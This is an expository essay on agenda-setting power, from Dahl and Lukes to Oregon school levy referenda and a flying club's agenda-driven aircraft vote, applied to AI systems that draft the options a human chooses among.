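# Agenda-setting power when AI systems choose the options a human decides among

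## What it means to control someone's options

Agenda control is the power to influence an outcome by deciding which options people consider, in what order, or what happens if they reject them all. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in city governments, legislatures and committees. AI systems now have some of this power because they draft plans, shortlist job candidates and block certain actions before a human makes the final choice.

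Suppose a transport official has to cut a city's bus budget by a tenth, and an AI system drafts three plans, which are to close the night routes, run every route less often, or close four lines in the suburbs. She signs the plan to close the night routes. She has decided to close those routes and keep the suburban lines. But if the city could also have raised parking charges and kept every bus running, she did not decide that some riders had to lose a service, because she was not offered such a plan. Her signature does not record what else the city could have done, why the system drafted only these plans, or what would have happened if she had refused to sign.

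The menu is the set of options that reach the person who decides, called the chooser. The feasible set is everything the city could carry out, whether or not anyone presents it. The menu composer is the person, body or AI system that determines which feasible options reach the menu. The fallback is what happens if the chooser rejects the whole menu, such as an automatic 10% cut on every route. The free choice is what the chooser would have selected from the whole feasible set.

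### Decisions, nondecisions and wants

Most modern work on the subject challenges a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957). One party, A, has as much power over another, B, as A has ability to make B do "something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight has power over them, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway.

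Dahl turned this into a subtraction:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

M is the amount of A's power over B with respect to x. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The formula has no term for A's intentions, which makes it easy to extend to software, although Dahl confined power to relations among people.

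One of Dahl's illustrations is already a case of agenda control. The president of a corporation announces new policies, and the top officials comply at once. An investigation then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to the president beforehand. Dahl's lesson was that a researcher must find out who moved before whom. That is sound, but it doesn't establish how much control the sales head had, because the president may have rejected nine of the sales head's proposals for every one he announced.

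Dahl's definition is broad enough to cover someone who writes the menu of options, but his method of collecting evidence was narrower. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes describes how Dahl studied New Haven for *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl examined concrete decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each, he recorded who had initiated the alternative that won, who had vetoed someone else's alternative, and whose proposals had failed. He then added up successes and defeats, and considered the people with the largest share of the successes the most influential.

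Applied to the bus plans, the same tally gives the drafting system one success, for the plan that won, and two defeats. It gives the official two successes, if turning a plan down counts as a veto. She scores higher than the system, and would do so by the same margin if the system had drafted the two losing plans to lose. The tally also leaves out the parking charge.

In their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described two forms of power. The first is winning open disputes, and the second is keeping issues or options from coming to a decision at all. Stone (2006) places the article outside both the elitist camp of the time, which found a ruling few in American cities, and the pluralist camp around Dahl, which found power spread among many groups.

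A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) introduced terms for the second face of power in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. Nondecision-making is the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Here, a nondecision means a demand or option that someone suppresses or that nobody ever raises, so that no choice about it is recorded. A council that votes to postpone a housing scheme, by contrast, has made a decision, and the minutes will show it. Bachrach and Baratz take their example of a nondecision from a study of a small town under the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, though nobody had ruled against them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training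 held most of the leading posts.

Bachrach and Baratz later narrowed the idea. According to Lukes, their 1970 book defines a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A demand can fail before anyone voices it, while its supporters still keep it among themselves, before it reaches the body that could act on it, or when officials come to carry it out. The change answered critics who said that nobody can observe a non-event. Their objection is easier to judge against a real case, such as air pollution in Gary, Indiana. Lukes thought the new definition conceded too much, because the bias of a system can exclude issues without any individual having chosen or intended it. The 1963 wording seems to fit menus drafted by an AI system better, since the system may leave out the parking charge even though nobody at the developer or in the city government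 ever decided against it.

Lukes added a third face of power, the shaping of wants. If some people can get others to want what serves those in power, no grievance forms and a researcher finds no conflict to study. Suppose years of memos from the same drafting system had led the official to believe that parking is not a transport department's concern. She would then pass over the parking charge even if she could choose from the whole feasible set. Her free choice would match her actual choice, so comparing the two would not reveal the influence.

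### Options that AI systems create and remove

Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies this tradition to AI. It starts from Dahl's relation, in which one party gets another to do what she otherwise would not, and distinguishes three ways of doing this: affecting her prospects directly, changing her options, and changing her beliefs and desires. AI systems do all three, but Lazar's discussion of options is the most relevant to menus.

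Some systems remove options. For example, an image generator might block pictures of a celebrity's face for everyone who relies on it. Lazar calls this "technological management," a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. The designer makes the unwanted act impossible, whereas a lawmaker would penalize it. Other systems create options, as when a social network suggests a person to befriend or an advertising system shows someone a job posting she would not easily have found. Lazar counts this as power too, which seems right, because choosing who sees the posting affects who gets the chance to apply.

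Leaving an option off a menu shrinks the menu but not the feasible set, while blocking the option shrinks both. The bus official can still think of parking charges and ask for a fourth plan, but a user whose tool refuses a request cannot get the option just by thinking of it, at least not inside that tool.

Neither is bad in itself. Lazar's examples include a four-foot boundary that Meta put around each user's avatar in its virtual world, which stops other users from coming closer without consent. This removes an option from some people to protect others. But he holds that good ends are not enough to justify power. Some people's power over others is presumptively objectionable on grounds of freedom, equality and collective self-determination, and fully answering that objection also requires that the right people exercise the power and follow proper procedures. So even if a composer always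 shows the official her favourite plan, the city may have had no right to appoint that composer.

Lazar judges the size of a power by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people A has it over). A drafting system differs from a clerk most in concentration. If a clerk never thinks of parking charges, the omission affects one city, but the same blind spot in a system used by two hundred cities affects bus riders in all of them, and no single official sees anything odd. Under Lazar's rough test, the system itself holds the power if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and operates outside any other agent's effective control. If its designers or deployers keep effective control, the power belongs to them.

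*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls this kind of control "selection power" and defines it as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the candidate options, controlling which of them it presents, and structuring their framing and rationale. Framing needs separate treatment because it can change a choice even when the options stay the same.

### Two ranges and a benchmark

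William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), a review of attempts to define influence, describes the idea that power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes, so someone who cannot narrow the range of what may happen has no control over the future. This idea is a starting point for measuring how much of an outcome the composer fixed. The composer and the chooser might each narrow the range, so it makes sense to measure each one's effect while holding the other's choices constant.

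The composer's range is the number of different outcomes that can result when the menu changes but the chooser stays the same. The chooser's range is the number that can result when people with different priorities choose from the same menu. Suppose a menu lists three bus plans, and one official would save the night buses, another the suburban lines and a third the frequency of service. The chooser's range is then three. If two of the plans turn out to break the city's contract with its drivers, every sensible official will sign the remaining one, so the range is one, even though the menu still lists three plans and looks like a choice.

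Each party's range covers what it could bring about. The benchmark for how the composer actually used its range is what the chooser would have picked for herself under free choice. A composer with a very wide range may use it to give her exactly that option.

Approval rates are a poor substitute for any of this. Bachrach and Baratz borrow a "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. If a President submits to Congress only the bills that a majority will like, all of them may be enacted, but that doesn't show he has power over Congress, and Congress may well have power over him. Similarly, an official who signs everything a drafting system gives her might be under its control, or the system might have adapted to what she signs. Replacing her would help to show which. If the drafts change to suit her successor, the system is adapting to the official. If the drafts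 stay the same and the successor signs them too, the case that the system is in control is much stronger, though the two officials may share the same tastes.

### Ten options, three of them shown

A small example shows how the measure behaves. The case is invented, and the figures are the author's own arithmetic.

Suppose a chooser ranks ten feasible options from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) and takes the best option on whatever menu she sees. The composer knows her ranking and must show exactly three options. It can get her to choose the option ranked 3 by showing it with those ranked 1 and 2, and the option ranked 7 by showing it with any two she likes less. It can't get her to choose the options ranked 1 or 2, because any menu of three that contains one of them also contains something better. The composer's range is therefore eight of the ten options. In general, a composer that must show k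 of n options can bring about any option except the chooser's k − 1 worst, which leaves n − k + 1.

The chooser's range on any such menu is at most three. People with different rankings in her position could bring about any of the options shown, but none of the other seven.

If the composer has no aims and draws the three options at random, each of the 120 possible menus is equally likely. The best option is worth 10 on 36 of them, 9 on 28, 8 on 21, and so on down to 3 on only one. The average result is 8.25. The general formula for k options drawn from n is k(n + 1)/(k + 1), here 3 × 11/4.

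| Options shown | Outcomes the composer can bring about | Worst of them | Average from a random menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 9.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A longer menu helps the chooser a lot when the composer is indifferent, but rather little when the composer is working against her. If the options are picked at random, going from one to three raises her average result by half. If the composer knows her ranking and wants a bad result, the two extra options only rule out her two worst outcomes, because the composer fills those places with things she will reject. A rule that an AI system must always offer three alternatives therefore gives weak protection if nobody checks how the system chose the other two.

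Suppose the chooser can reject the menu and keep a fallback worth 5 to her, and does so whenever nothing on the menu beats it. The composer can then get her to choose any of the five options worth 6 to 10, or leave her with the fallback by showing three options worth 5 or less. Her worst possible result rises from 3 to 5. When the menu is random, the same fallback raises her average result only from 8.25 to about 8.29. If the fallback is worth only 2, the composer can again get her to choose any of the original eight options, which is why a composer who can also make refusal more painful gains so much. With a menu of one, like the take-it-or-leave-it school budgets that Oregon voters faced, the fallback is the only limit on the composer.

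The outcome also depends on the composer's aims. A composer who wants what the chooser wants shows her the option worth 10, so she gets what she would have chosen from the full set without reading the other seven options. A hostile composer is the opposite extreme, and probably less common. If the composer's preferences are simply unrelated to hers, and it steers her towards whichever of its eight reachable options it likes best, she averages 6.5, well below the 8.25 she would average with a random menu. A decent fallback protects her mainly against composers pursuing aims other than hers. In this case, if she has the fallback worth 5 and the composer prefers all five remaining options to having the menu rejected, her average rises to 8.

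Much of the composer's control also depends on knowing the chooser's ranking, most of all when the composer wants an option the chooser dislikes. A composer that wants the option worth 3 but has to pick its two companions at random from the other nine succeeds in one case out of 36, because only one pair consists of two worse options. If it wants the option worth 8, random companions work in 21 cases out of 36.

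All this assumes that the chooser has a settled ranking, judges each option correctly, and is unaffected by order or wording. A chooser who misjudges what she reads could still pick an option worth 1 or 2, and one whose ranking shifts with the accompanying memo is subject to Lukes's third face of power. The chooser also cannot ask for more options or think up her own, as real officials can if they have the time. The values are ranks, so an average of 8.25 does not measure welfare. The step from 8 to 10 may be trivial, or it may be the difference between keeping the night buses and losing them.

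Free choice has its own difficulty, because it depends on the chooser being able to compare all ten options properly. Someone with only an afternoon might choose worse from ten full plans than from three good ones, in which case the composer has helped by leaving options out. In real cases, the researcher also has no ready list of what was feasible. For the bus budget, the researcher would have to find out what other cities did when they faced the same cut.

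## Oregon school budgets: one proposal, accept or reject

For most of the twentieth century, an Oregon school board that needed more money than the law let it raise on its own had to ask the district's voters. The board named a sum, and the voters accepted or rejected it. They could not vote for a smaller sum unless the board offered one. If they said no, the district could levy only what the law allowed without their consent. A coding assistant that asks permission to run a command gives its user the same kind of choice. Oregon is easier to study because every option was an amount of money and state law fixed the fallback for each district.

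The fallback depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, give a slightly simplified version of the rule:

fallback = base × 1.06^(year − 1916)

By 1971 the multiplier had reached about 25, so a district with a base of $10,000 could raise roughly $247,000 without a vote. Many districts had a tiny base or none, so their fallback if voters rejected a levy was close to zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to put a levy on the ballot every year.

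Where the fallback budget was almost nothing, rejecting a levy closed the schools. In 1985 the voters of Sandy, a town of 3,900 people east of Portland, repeatedly refused their school board's request. The board trimmed $114,000 and warned that the schools would close without a $2.2 million levy. The levy failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later (Los Angeles Times, *Voters Threaten District Closures*, 1985). The board then called another vote on the same sum. Verne Duncan, the state's superintendent of schools, recalled that in better times such a warning had been enough, because nobody could imagine letting the schools close.

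### Why a worse fallback brings a bigger budget

Suppose a single voter decides the election. Her ideal budget is 100, and her loss from any budget is its distance from 100, whether above or below. The officials know this and want as much money as they can get. If she rejects their proposal, the law sets a fallback budget of 40.

If she votes no, she gets 40 and a loss of 60. She will therefore accept any proposal that costs her no more than 60, which means anything from 40 to 160, and the officials ask for 160. (At exactly 160 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Cautious officials would ask for slightly less.) If the fallback is 80, saying no costs her only 20, so the most they can get is 120. For any fallback below her ideal:

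largest approved budget = ideal + (ideal − fallback) = 2 × ideal − fallback

Every dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the budget. If the fallback is 100, the voter already has what she wants and will reject any increase. If it is 120, she would vote for a cut, but the officials don't propose one and the budget stays at 120.

| Fallback | Budgets the voter would accept | Budget the officials get | Distance from her ideal |
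|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 40 to 160 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 to 120 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | only 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 to 120 | 120 | 20 |

The second column shows the officials' range. The voter has at most two options, the proposal and the fallback. If she could choose freely, she would pick 100 in every row, so the last column measures how far the officials' monopoly over proposals moves the result from 100.

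When an election has many voters with symmetric losses, each voter prefers a proposal to a lower fallback if her ideal is above the midpoint between the two. With a fallback of 40 and a proposal of 160, the midpoint is 100, so the proposal passes if at least half the voters have an ideal of 100 or more, and the median voter is decisive. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume symmetry. They prove that if each voter has one ideal budget and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction, lowering a fallback that is already below the median ideal never reduces the approved budget. Without symmetry, the decisive voter may not be the median one and may change as the fallback changes.

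Assuming that the voter dislikes a shortfall and an excess equally probably understates the officials' power. If a missing dollar hurts her twice as much as an extra one, perhaps because closed schools would leave her children at home, a fallback of 40 is as bad for her as an excess of 120, and she will accept a budget as high as 220.

Voters can therefore be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result that Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". A person who wants low taxes might well support a law that puts every school dollar to a vote. But under that law a no vote means zero dollars and no schools, so she would accept an inflated budget rather than lose the schools. If the board could levy 80 on its own authority, she could vote no and the schools would still have that amount.

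Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a bill then before Congress, which would have required legislators to review and reauthorize federal programs every five years. Its supporters wanted to end outdated programs, but when most legislators want to keep a program, the threat of a zero budget strengthens the agency that writes the request. In their similar example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, voters will approve more spending on a new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a bridge worth building does not depend on the condition of the old one.

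The officials' aims matter too. Romer and Rosenthal assume that officials want the largest possible budget, and point out that a superintendent can sincerely want this because he thinks schooling is important. If the officials instead want 130 and no more, any fallback of 70 or less gives them 130, so lowering it below 70 makes no difference.

### Evidence from the 1971 elections

If competition between proposals pushed budgets towards the median voter's ideal, the fallback would have no effect on spending. Oregon allowed a test because the fallback in 1971 depended on spending in 1916, which officials could no longer change. The test is imperfect because a town that spent freely on schools in 1916 may still have wanted to in 1971. High fallbacks and high budgets would then tend to go together, which would hide some of the fallback's effect.

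Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. Of these, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated the proposals and votes together, accounting for family income, the share of the tax that a typical home paid, and the number of students per family.

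They found a threshold at about $211 per student, which they interpret as the minimum a district needed to keep its schools open. Boards with a fallback just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than boards with a fallback just above it. Above the threshold, however, proposals rose by about 1.8% for every 10% increase in the fallback. On those estimates, a district with a fallback of twice the threshold would have proposed about as much as a district facing closure.

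This differs from the simple formula, in which each extra dollar of fallback lowers the budget by a dollar. The data support the part of the model about closure but do not show the steady decline. The upward slope could come from long-standing local tastes for schooling or from uncertainty about turnout, which makes the predicted direction ambiguous. The 14.3% figure compares districts with one another, so it does not measure how far any budget was from what voters would have chosen freely, which nobody observed.

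Districts that held no vote provide separate evidence. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, summarize earlier work in which these districts, as a group, spent over 99% of what the law let them raise. Portland, whose fallback was high, usually did without a referendum. This pattern matches the last row of the table. It also suggests that boards were not trying to give voters their ideal budget, since boards with that aim would sometimes have levied less than the maximum.

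The voters' ignorance also helped the boards. Oregon gave districts an average of $229 per student in state aid, whether or not the local levy passed. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the share of this aid voters failed to take into account was 0.97, with a standard error of about 0.2. They inferred this from spending patterns, so it describes how voters behaved and is only indirect evidence of what they knew. Each dollar of aid added a dollar to school spending without lowering local taxes, and the aid raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%.

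The same ignorance made the fallback look worse than it was. The average aid was larger than the $211 threshold, so voters who counted it would have seen that nearly every district could keep its schools open after a defeat. Because voters didn't count it, many boards could also gain the 14.3% that came with the threat of closure. The voter in the model compares the proposal with what she believes the fallback is, so a board benefits if she underestimates it.

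### Uncertain turnout and second attempts

The simple model assumes one vote and officials who know exactly how it will go. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) added uncertain turnout and the chance to hold another vote if a proposal failed. Oregon school boards could hold several votes a year, up to eight under some versions of the law.

A board that can hold several votes should start with a high request and lower it if it fails, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the fallback is 40, a request for 160 passes half the time, and a request for 140 passes nine times in ten. With only one vote, the board should ask for 140, which brings in 130 on average, while asking for 160 brings in 100. With two votes, asking for 160 first and then 140 if that fails brings in 145 on average, compared with 139 for asking for 140 both times.

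Most boards barely lowered their requests after a defeat, if they lowered them at all. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote in 1971, 16 asked for the same amount again, three asked for more, and 23 asked for less, but only ten cut the request by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues estimated how far boards corrected their requests in response to the vote, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.22 with a standard error just as large. They found no reliable sign that officials learned from defeat, although with 42 districts they could have missed a modest amount of learning.

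The boards may have had a good reason to ask for the same budget again. Turnout tended to rise in later votes, and Ladha and colleagues mention a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed the identical one. More women with school-age children voted the second time. Some people who had voted no may also have changed their minds as closure came nearer, in which case repeating the request was a way to use the threat of closure.

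Defeats were also hard to interpret. Some parents in Sandy told the Los Angeles Times that voting down the levy was their only way to object to lessons about drugs and sex. Others resented the teachers' pay rise or couldn't afford the tax. They all cast the same vote, so the board could not tell who would have paid for a smaller budget and who was angry about the curriculum.

Officials had considerable control, but they could not get whatever they asked for, because voters were less likely to approve excessive requests. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 per student too much in an average district would have reduced the yes vote at the first election from 53.5% to 44.6%.

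### The safety net of 1987–1990

In May 1977 Oregon voters rejected a change to the fallback. Measure 1 would have limited school boards to two levy elections a year unless voters petitioned for more. After two defeats, boards could have levied roughly the previous year's amount, with a limited increase. About 69% of voters opposed it, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*. By 1987 schools had closed nine times in eleven years for lack of an approved levy. In May 1987 voters passed a constitutional amendment, known as the safety net, with 55.5% of the vote. It let districts keep levying as much as voters had last approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*.

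In the model, the safety net should take away most of the officials' advantage. Suppose last year's budget was 100, which matched the voter's ideal, and costs then rise by 5%, so she now wants 105. With a fallback of zero, the officials could get 210. With the safety net, the fallback is 100 and they can get at most 110.

*The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the safety-net years with the years before and found that the new rule "sharply limited" officials' ability to win large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is stronger evidence that the fallback matters than the 1971 comparison, because the law raised the fallback, so the result depends less on differences dating from 1916 between towns.

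The safety net kept schools open but did not prevent cuts. Within months, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students, were running on it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in September 1987. In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports. Critics began to call the net a "safety noose." They had a point, because it did not rise with prices. If costs go up by 5% a year and voters approve nothing new, then after three years the voter in the example wants about 116 while the fallback is still 100. Officials could then get about 132 approved, so the threat of a low fallback slowly returns.

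The voters in these districts may also not have gotten what they wanted. After a $500,000 levy failed in La Grande, the superintendent said that the community had decided not to fund band, choir, drama, sports and buses for rural students. But residents had voted only on whether to approve the $500,000. A resident willing to pay only for the buses could not vote for that.

In November 1990 Oregon voters passed Measure 5, a property tax limit that effectively ended local control of school finance, according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022).

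### Rival proposals

Officials can get a voter who wants a budget of 100 to approve 160 only because nobody offers her 120. If a rival could propose 120, she would choose it, and a second rival could then win with 110. In Romer and Rosenthal's account, ordinary competition leads to the median voter's ideal budget, but in 1978 they left open whether imperfect competition for the right to propose would also lead there.

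In the early 1980s, Oregon boards could offer voters a second option, though a second option from the same board is a weaker test of competition. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, use elections from 1980 to 1983 to test the prediction that boards should not offer one. In the example, a voter who would accept 160 to avoid 40 can reject 160 and vote for 120 if both are on the ballot. A board that wants a large budget therefore does better by offering only one option.

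New York districts had no rival proposers either, but their fallback was much better. Romer and colleagues studied 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. If voters rejected its budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that covered salaries and ordinary running costs, though it might have to drop activities such as interscholastic sports. Voters in 142 districts rejected the first budget. Of the 120 districts that tried again, 65 passed a budget, and 60 districts ended the year on contingency. Those 60 did not spend noticeably more or less than the others.

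This is roughly what the model implies when the fallback is close to what the median voter wants. A board that wants the largest possible budget can then get only slightly more than a board that wants to please her. A good fallback can therefore provide much of the restraint that a rival would, although the New York data cannot show what a rival would have added.

Not every board asked for the most that voters would accept, either. A board that did should win about half the vote. In New York districts with more than 6,000 students, the average yes vote on the first try was 49.9%. In districts with fewer than 3,000, it was 63.9%, so many small districts could probably have asked for more. Romer and colleagues see signs that the larger boards wanted more money, but they attribute most of the gap in votes to the wider range of opinion in larger places. They also simulated a rule that would require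 60% approval without giving anyone else the right to propose, and estimated that it would reduce statewide spending per student by about 5%.

Voters could in principle have replaced the boards, since many were elected. Romer and Rosenthal doubted this constrained the boards much, because running for a school board takes time and money and mostly attracts people who want to spend more on schools than the median voter does.

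Initiatives, which let citizens put their own proposals on the ballot, are a more direct form of competition. Matsusaka and McCarty (2001), in *Political Resource Allocation*, show that the effect of initiatives depends on how faithfully representatives serve voters and how well they know what voters want. In their model, the initiative always makes voters better off if representatives are faithful, but not in general. A rival proposer is therefore a less certain remedy than it appears in the simple example.

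### The right to amend

If the voter could replace the board's figure with her own, she would change 160 to 100 and approve it, whether the fallback was 40 or 80. The officials would still decide whether to make a proposal. They would make one and accept 100 if the fallback was 40, but they would make no proposal if it was 120, because she could then cut the budget to 100. The right to amend therefore protects her from inflated requests, but unless she can also raise the subject herself, the officials can still exercise the second face of power by making no proposal.

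Romer and Rosenthal warn that legislatures may differ a good deal from school referenda, because legislators can trade votes, form coalitions and often amend proposals, which referendum voters cannot do. But they also expected the five-year reviews before Congress to backfire if committees had too much to review. A committee with no time to work out a better figure will tend to let the agency's request stand, so its formal right to change the number gives it little power.

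Allowing only one proposal has the advantage of always producing a decision. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, three voters want to spend different amounts, and the old bridge is in tolerable condition. Two of them would rather keep it than build the new bridge that the middle voter wants. That new bridge would beat any other new design, but at least one of those other designs would beat the old bridge, so every option would lose a vote against some other option. If the highway department makes a single proposal, the town either builds that bridge or keeps the old one. If anyone can propose an alternative at any time, the result depends on when the voting stops.

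## A flying club's aircraft purchase: the order in which options are eliminated

An Oregon school board could get more money than voters wanted because only the board could make proposals and voters stood to lose by voting no. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, researchers at the California Institute of Technology, had neither advantage when their flying club chose its aircraft in the 1970s, and they worked only on the agenda.

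The club had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who were both members, had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

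The club needed some agenda because 300 possible fleets make 44,850 pairs, far too many to vote on in an evening. Plott and Levine studied votes between groups of options, where each vote eliminates a whole group. A club might first vote on whether to own six planes or seven. If six wins, every fleet of seven is eliminated, including one that many members might have liked best. If each vote halves the list, nine votes are enough for 300 fleets.

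Levine and Plott designed the agenda to lead the club to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. This alone is weak evidence that the agenda decided the outcome, since the fleet might have won under any agenda, and they were reporting the success of their own plan. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) therefore also reports several series of laboratory experiments. A researcher can give laboratory groups the same options under different agendas, which nobody could do with the club. The experiments convinced Levine and Plott that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental."

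A member choosing between two groups of fleets does not know which fleet will finally win, so even if she has a clear ranking, she can vote in different ways. She might vote for the group that contains her favourite, avoid the group that contains her least favourite, or compare the groups' averages. Plott and Levine treated which of these rules each member used as random, so a designer doesn't have to predict every vote, only what a majority will probably do.

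Plott and Levine wrote that an agenda appeared to control a group "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or exactly what the influence depended on. By the time their agenda was used, discussions had already eliminated more than 99% of the possible fleets, so whoever led those discussions may have determined more of the outcome than Plott and Levine did. Such narrowing is common, and their law review article, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), describes groups that shorten a long list by common consent or let the chairman do it.

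### Majority preferences that form a cycle

The order of votes can decide the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a club has three members and three possible fleets.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Trainers | Tourers | Six-seaters |
| Business traveller | Tourers | Six-seaters | Trainers |
| Parent | Six-seaters | Trainers | Tourers |

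The student and the parent prefer trainers to tourers, the student and the business traveller prefer tourers to six-seaters, and the business traveller and the parent prefer six-seaters to trainers. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so each type of aircraft loses 2–1 to one of the others.

Now suppose the club holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining fleet.

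| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers or tourers | Trainers | Trainers or six-seaters | Six-seaters |
| Tourers or six-seaters | Tourers | Tourers or trainers | Trainers |
| Six-seaters or trainers | Six-seaters | Six-seaters or tourers | Tourers |

The fleet that enters the voting last always wins, so whoever sets the order can make any of the three win, even though all three are options and every vote is fair.

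Members who anticipate this can vote strategically, so the designer has to know how they vote as well as what they want. In the first row, the student knows that if trainers win the first vote, the club will end up with six-seaters, her last choice. If she votes for tourers instead, they win 2–1 and then beat six-seaters, so she gets her second choice. A designer who wants six-seaters can prevent this by using the order in the second row if he expects all three members to think ahead. Members will see that if tourers win the first vote, trainers will win the second, so the first vote is in effect between trainers and six-seaters, and six-seaters win.

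Much of the theoretical literature held that strategic voting greatly reduces the power of whoever sets the agenda. In 1987, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* challenged this view because the literature had considered only "amendment agendas," while Congress and committees often use other kinds. When all the types allowed by common parliamentary practice are available, agendas influence the outcome more, even when voters are strategic.

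An agenda can also lead a group to choose an option that every member ranks below another available one. In the example, the club could also have a fourth option, the same tourers from a dealer who charges more, which all three members rank just below the cheaper tourers. The club first votes between the cheaper tourers and trainers, and trainers win. Six-seaters then beat trainers. In the last vote, the student and the business traveller prefer even the more expensive tourers to six-seaters, so the club buys the tourers at the higher price.

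Cycles also make it hard to measure how much the agenda changed the result. For each of the first three fleets, a majority prefers another, so there is no agenda-free choice to use as a baseline. It therefore makes little sense to say that the agenda kept the club from the fleet it wanted. The overpriced tourers are an easier case, since everyone agrees that the club could have done better.

### McKelvey's theorem

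The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that such cycles can cover every possible option. In his model, options vary in two or more ways, such as the number of aircraft and the amount spent on each, and every combination is a point in a space. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Voters compare two options at a time and vote sincerely, and the majority wins.

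Under these assumptions, either some point loses to no other point in a majority vote, or a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. In the second case, a person can get any result if he or she knows the voters' preferences, is allowed to propose any point, and controls the order of votes.

The first case is rare. If options vary in only one way, like the school budgets in Oregon, the median voter's ideal beats every other option. If they vary in two or more ways, a stable winner requires an unusual symmetry. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia describe this symmetry for an odd number of voters as the Plott conditions, named after the same Charles Plott: one voter's ideal lies at the centre, and the other voters' ideals pair off on opposite sides of it, each pair on a straight line through the centre. A small change in one voter's taste usually breaks the symmetry.

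The theorem holds even when preferences are not measured by distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumed only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He concluded that agendas can still reach virtually any point, even one that all voters like less than a particular alternative.

Even if a point can be reached in theory, getting there may take many votes. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller studied the "yolk", which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. A proposal can beat the current one only if it lies no more than twice the yolk's radius further from the centre. If the radius is 1 and the designer wants a point 20 units out, he needs at least ten votes starting from the centre, and the committee would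 probably notice the proposals becoming more extreme. Moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away. In *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, the same three researchers argue that the yolk is typically small compared with the spread of the voters' ideals, so realistic agendas should mostly lead to central outcomes.

McKelvey's theorem therefore helps explain why order can matter so much in a group, but it doesn't by itself explain the flying club's decision. The theorem assumes a continuous space of options, while the club had a few hundred separate fleets to choose from. Votes between groups of fleets can also eliminate a good option even when preferences contain no cycle, and this can happen to a person choosing alone.

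### One person choosing alone

A person with a stable ranking has no cycles in her preferences. Suppose she compares ten options two at a time and always keeps the one she prefers. Her favourite wins every comparison it enters, so she ends with it after nine comparisons, whatever the order. An assistant that shows her two options at a time can't change the result through order alone, as long as all ten appear and the order doesn't affect her judgment.

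She loses this protection if she has to eliminate whole categories. Suppose category P holds options worth 10 and 1 to her, an average of 5.5, and category Q holds options worth 7 and 6, an average of 6.5. If she picks the category with the better average, she takes Q and ends with 7. She compared the averages correctly and her ranking has not changed, but she has lost the option worth 10.

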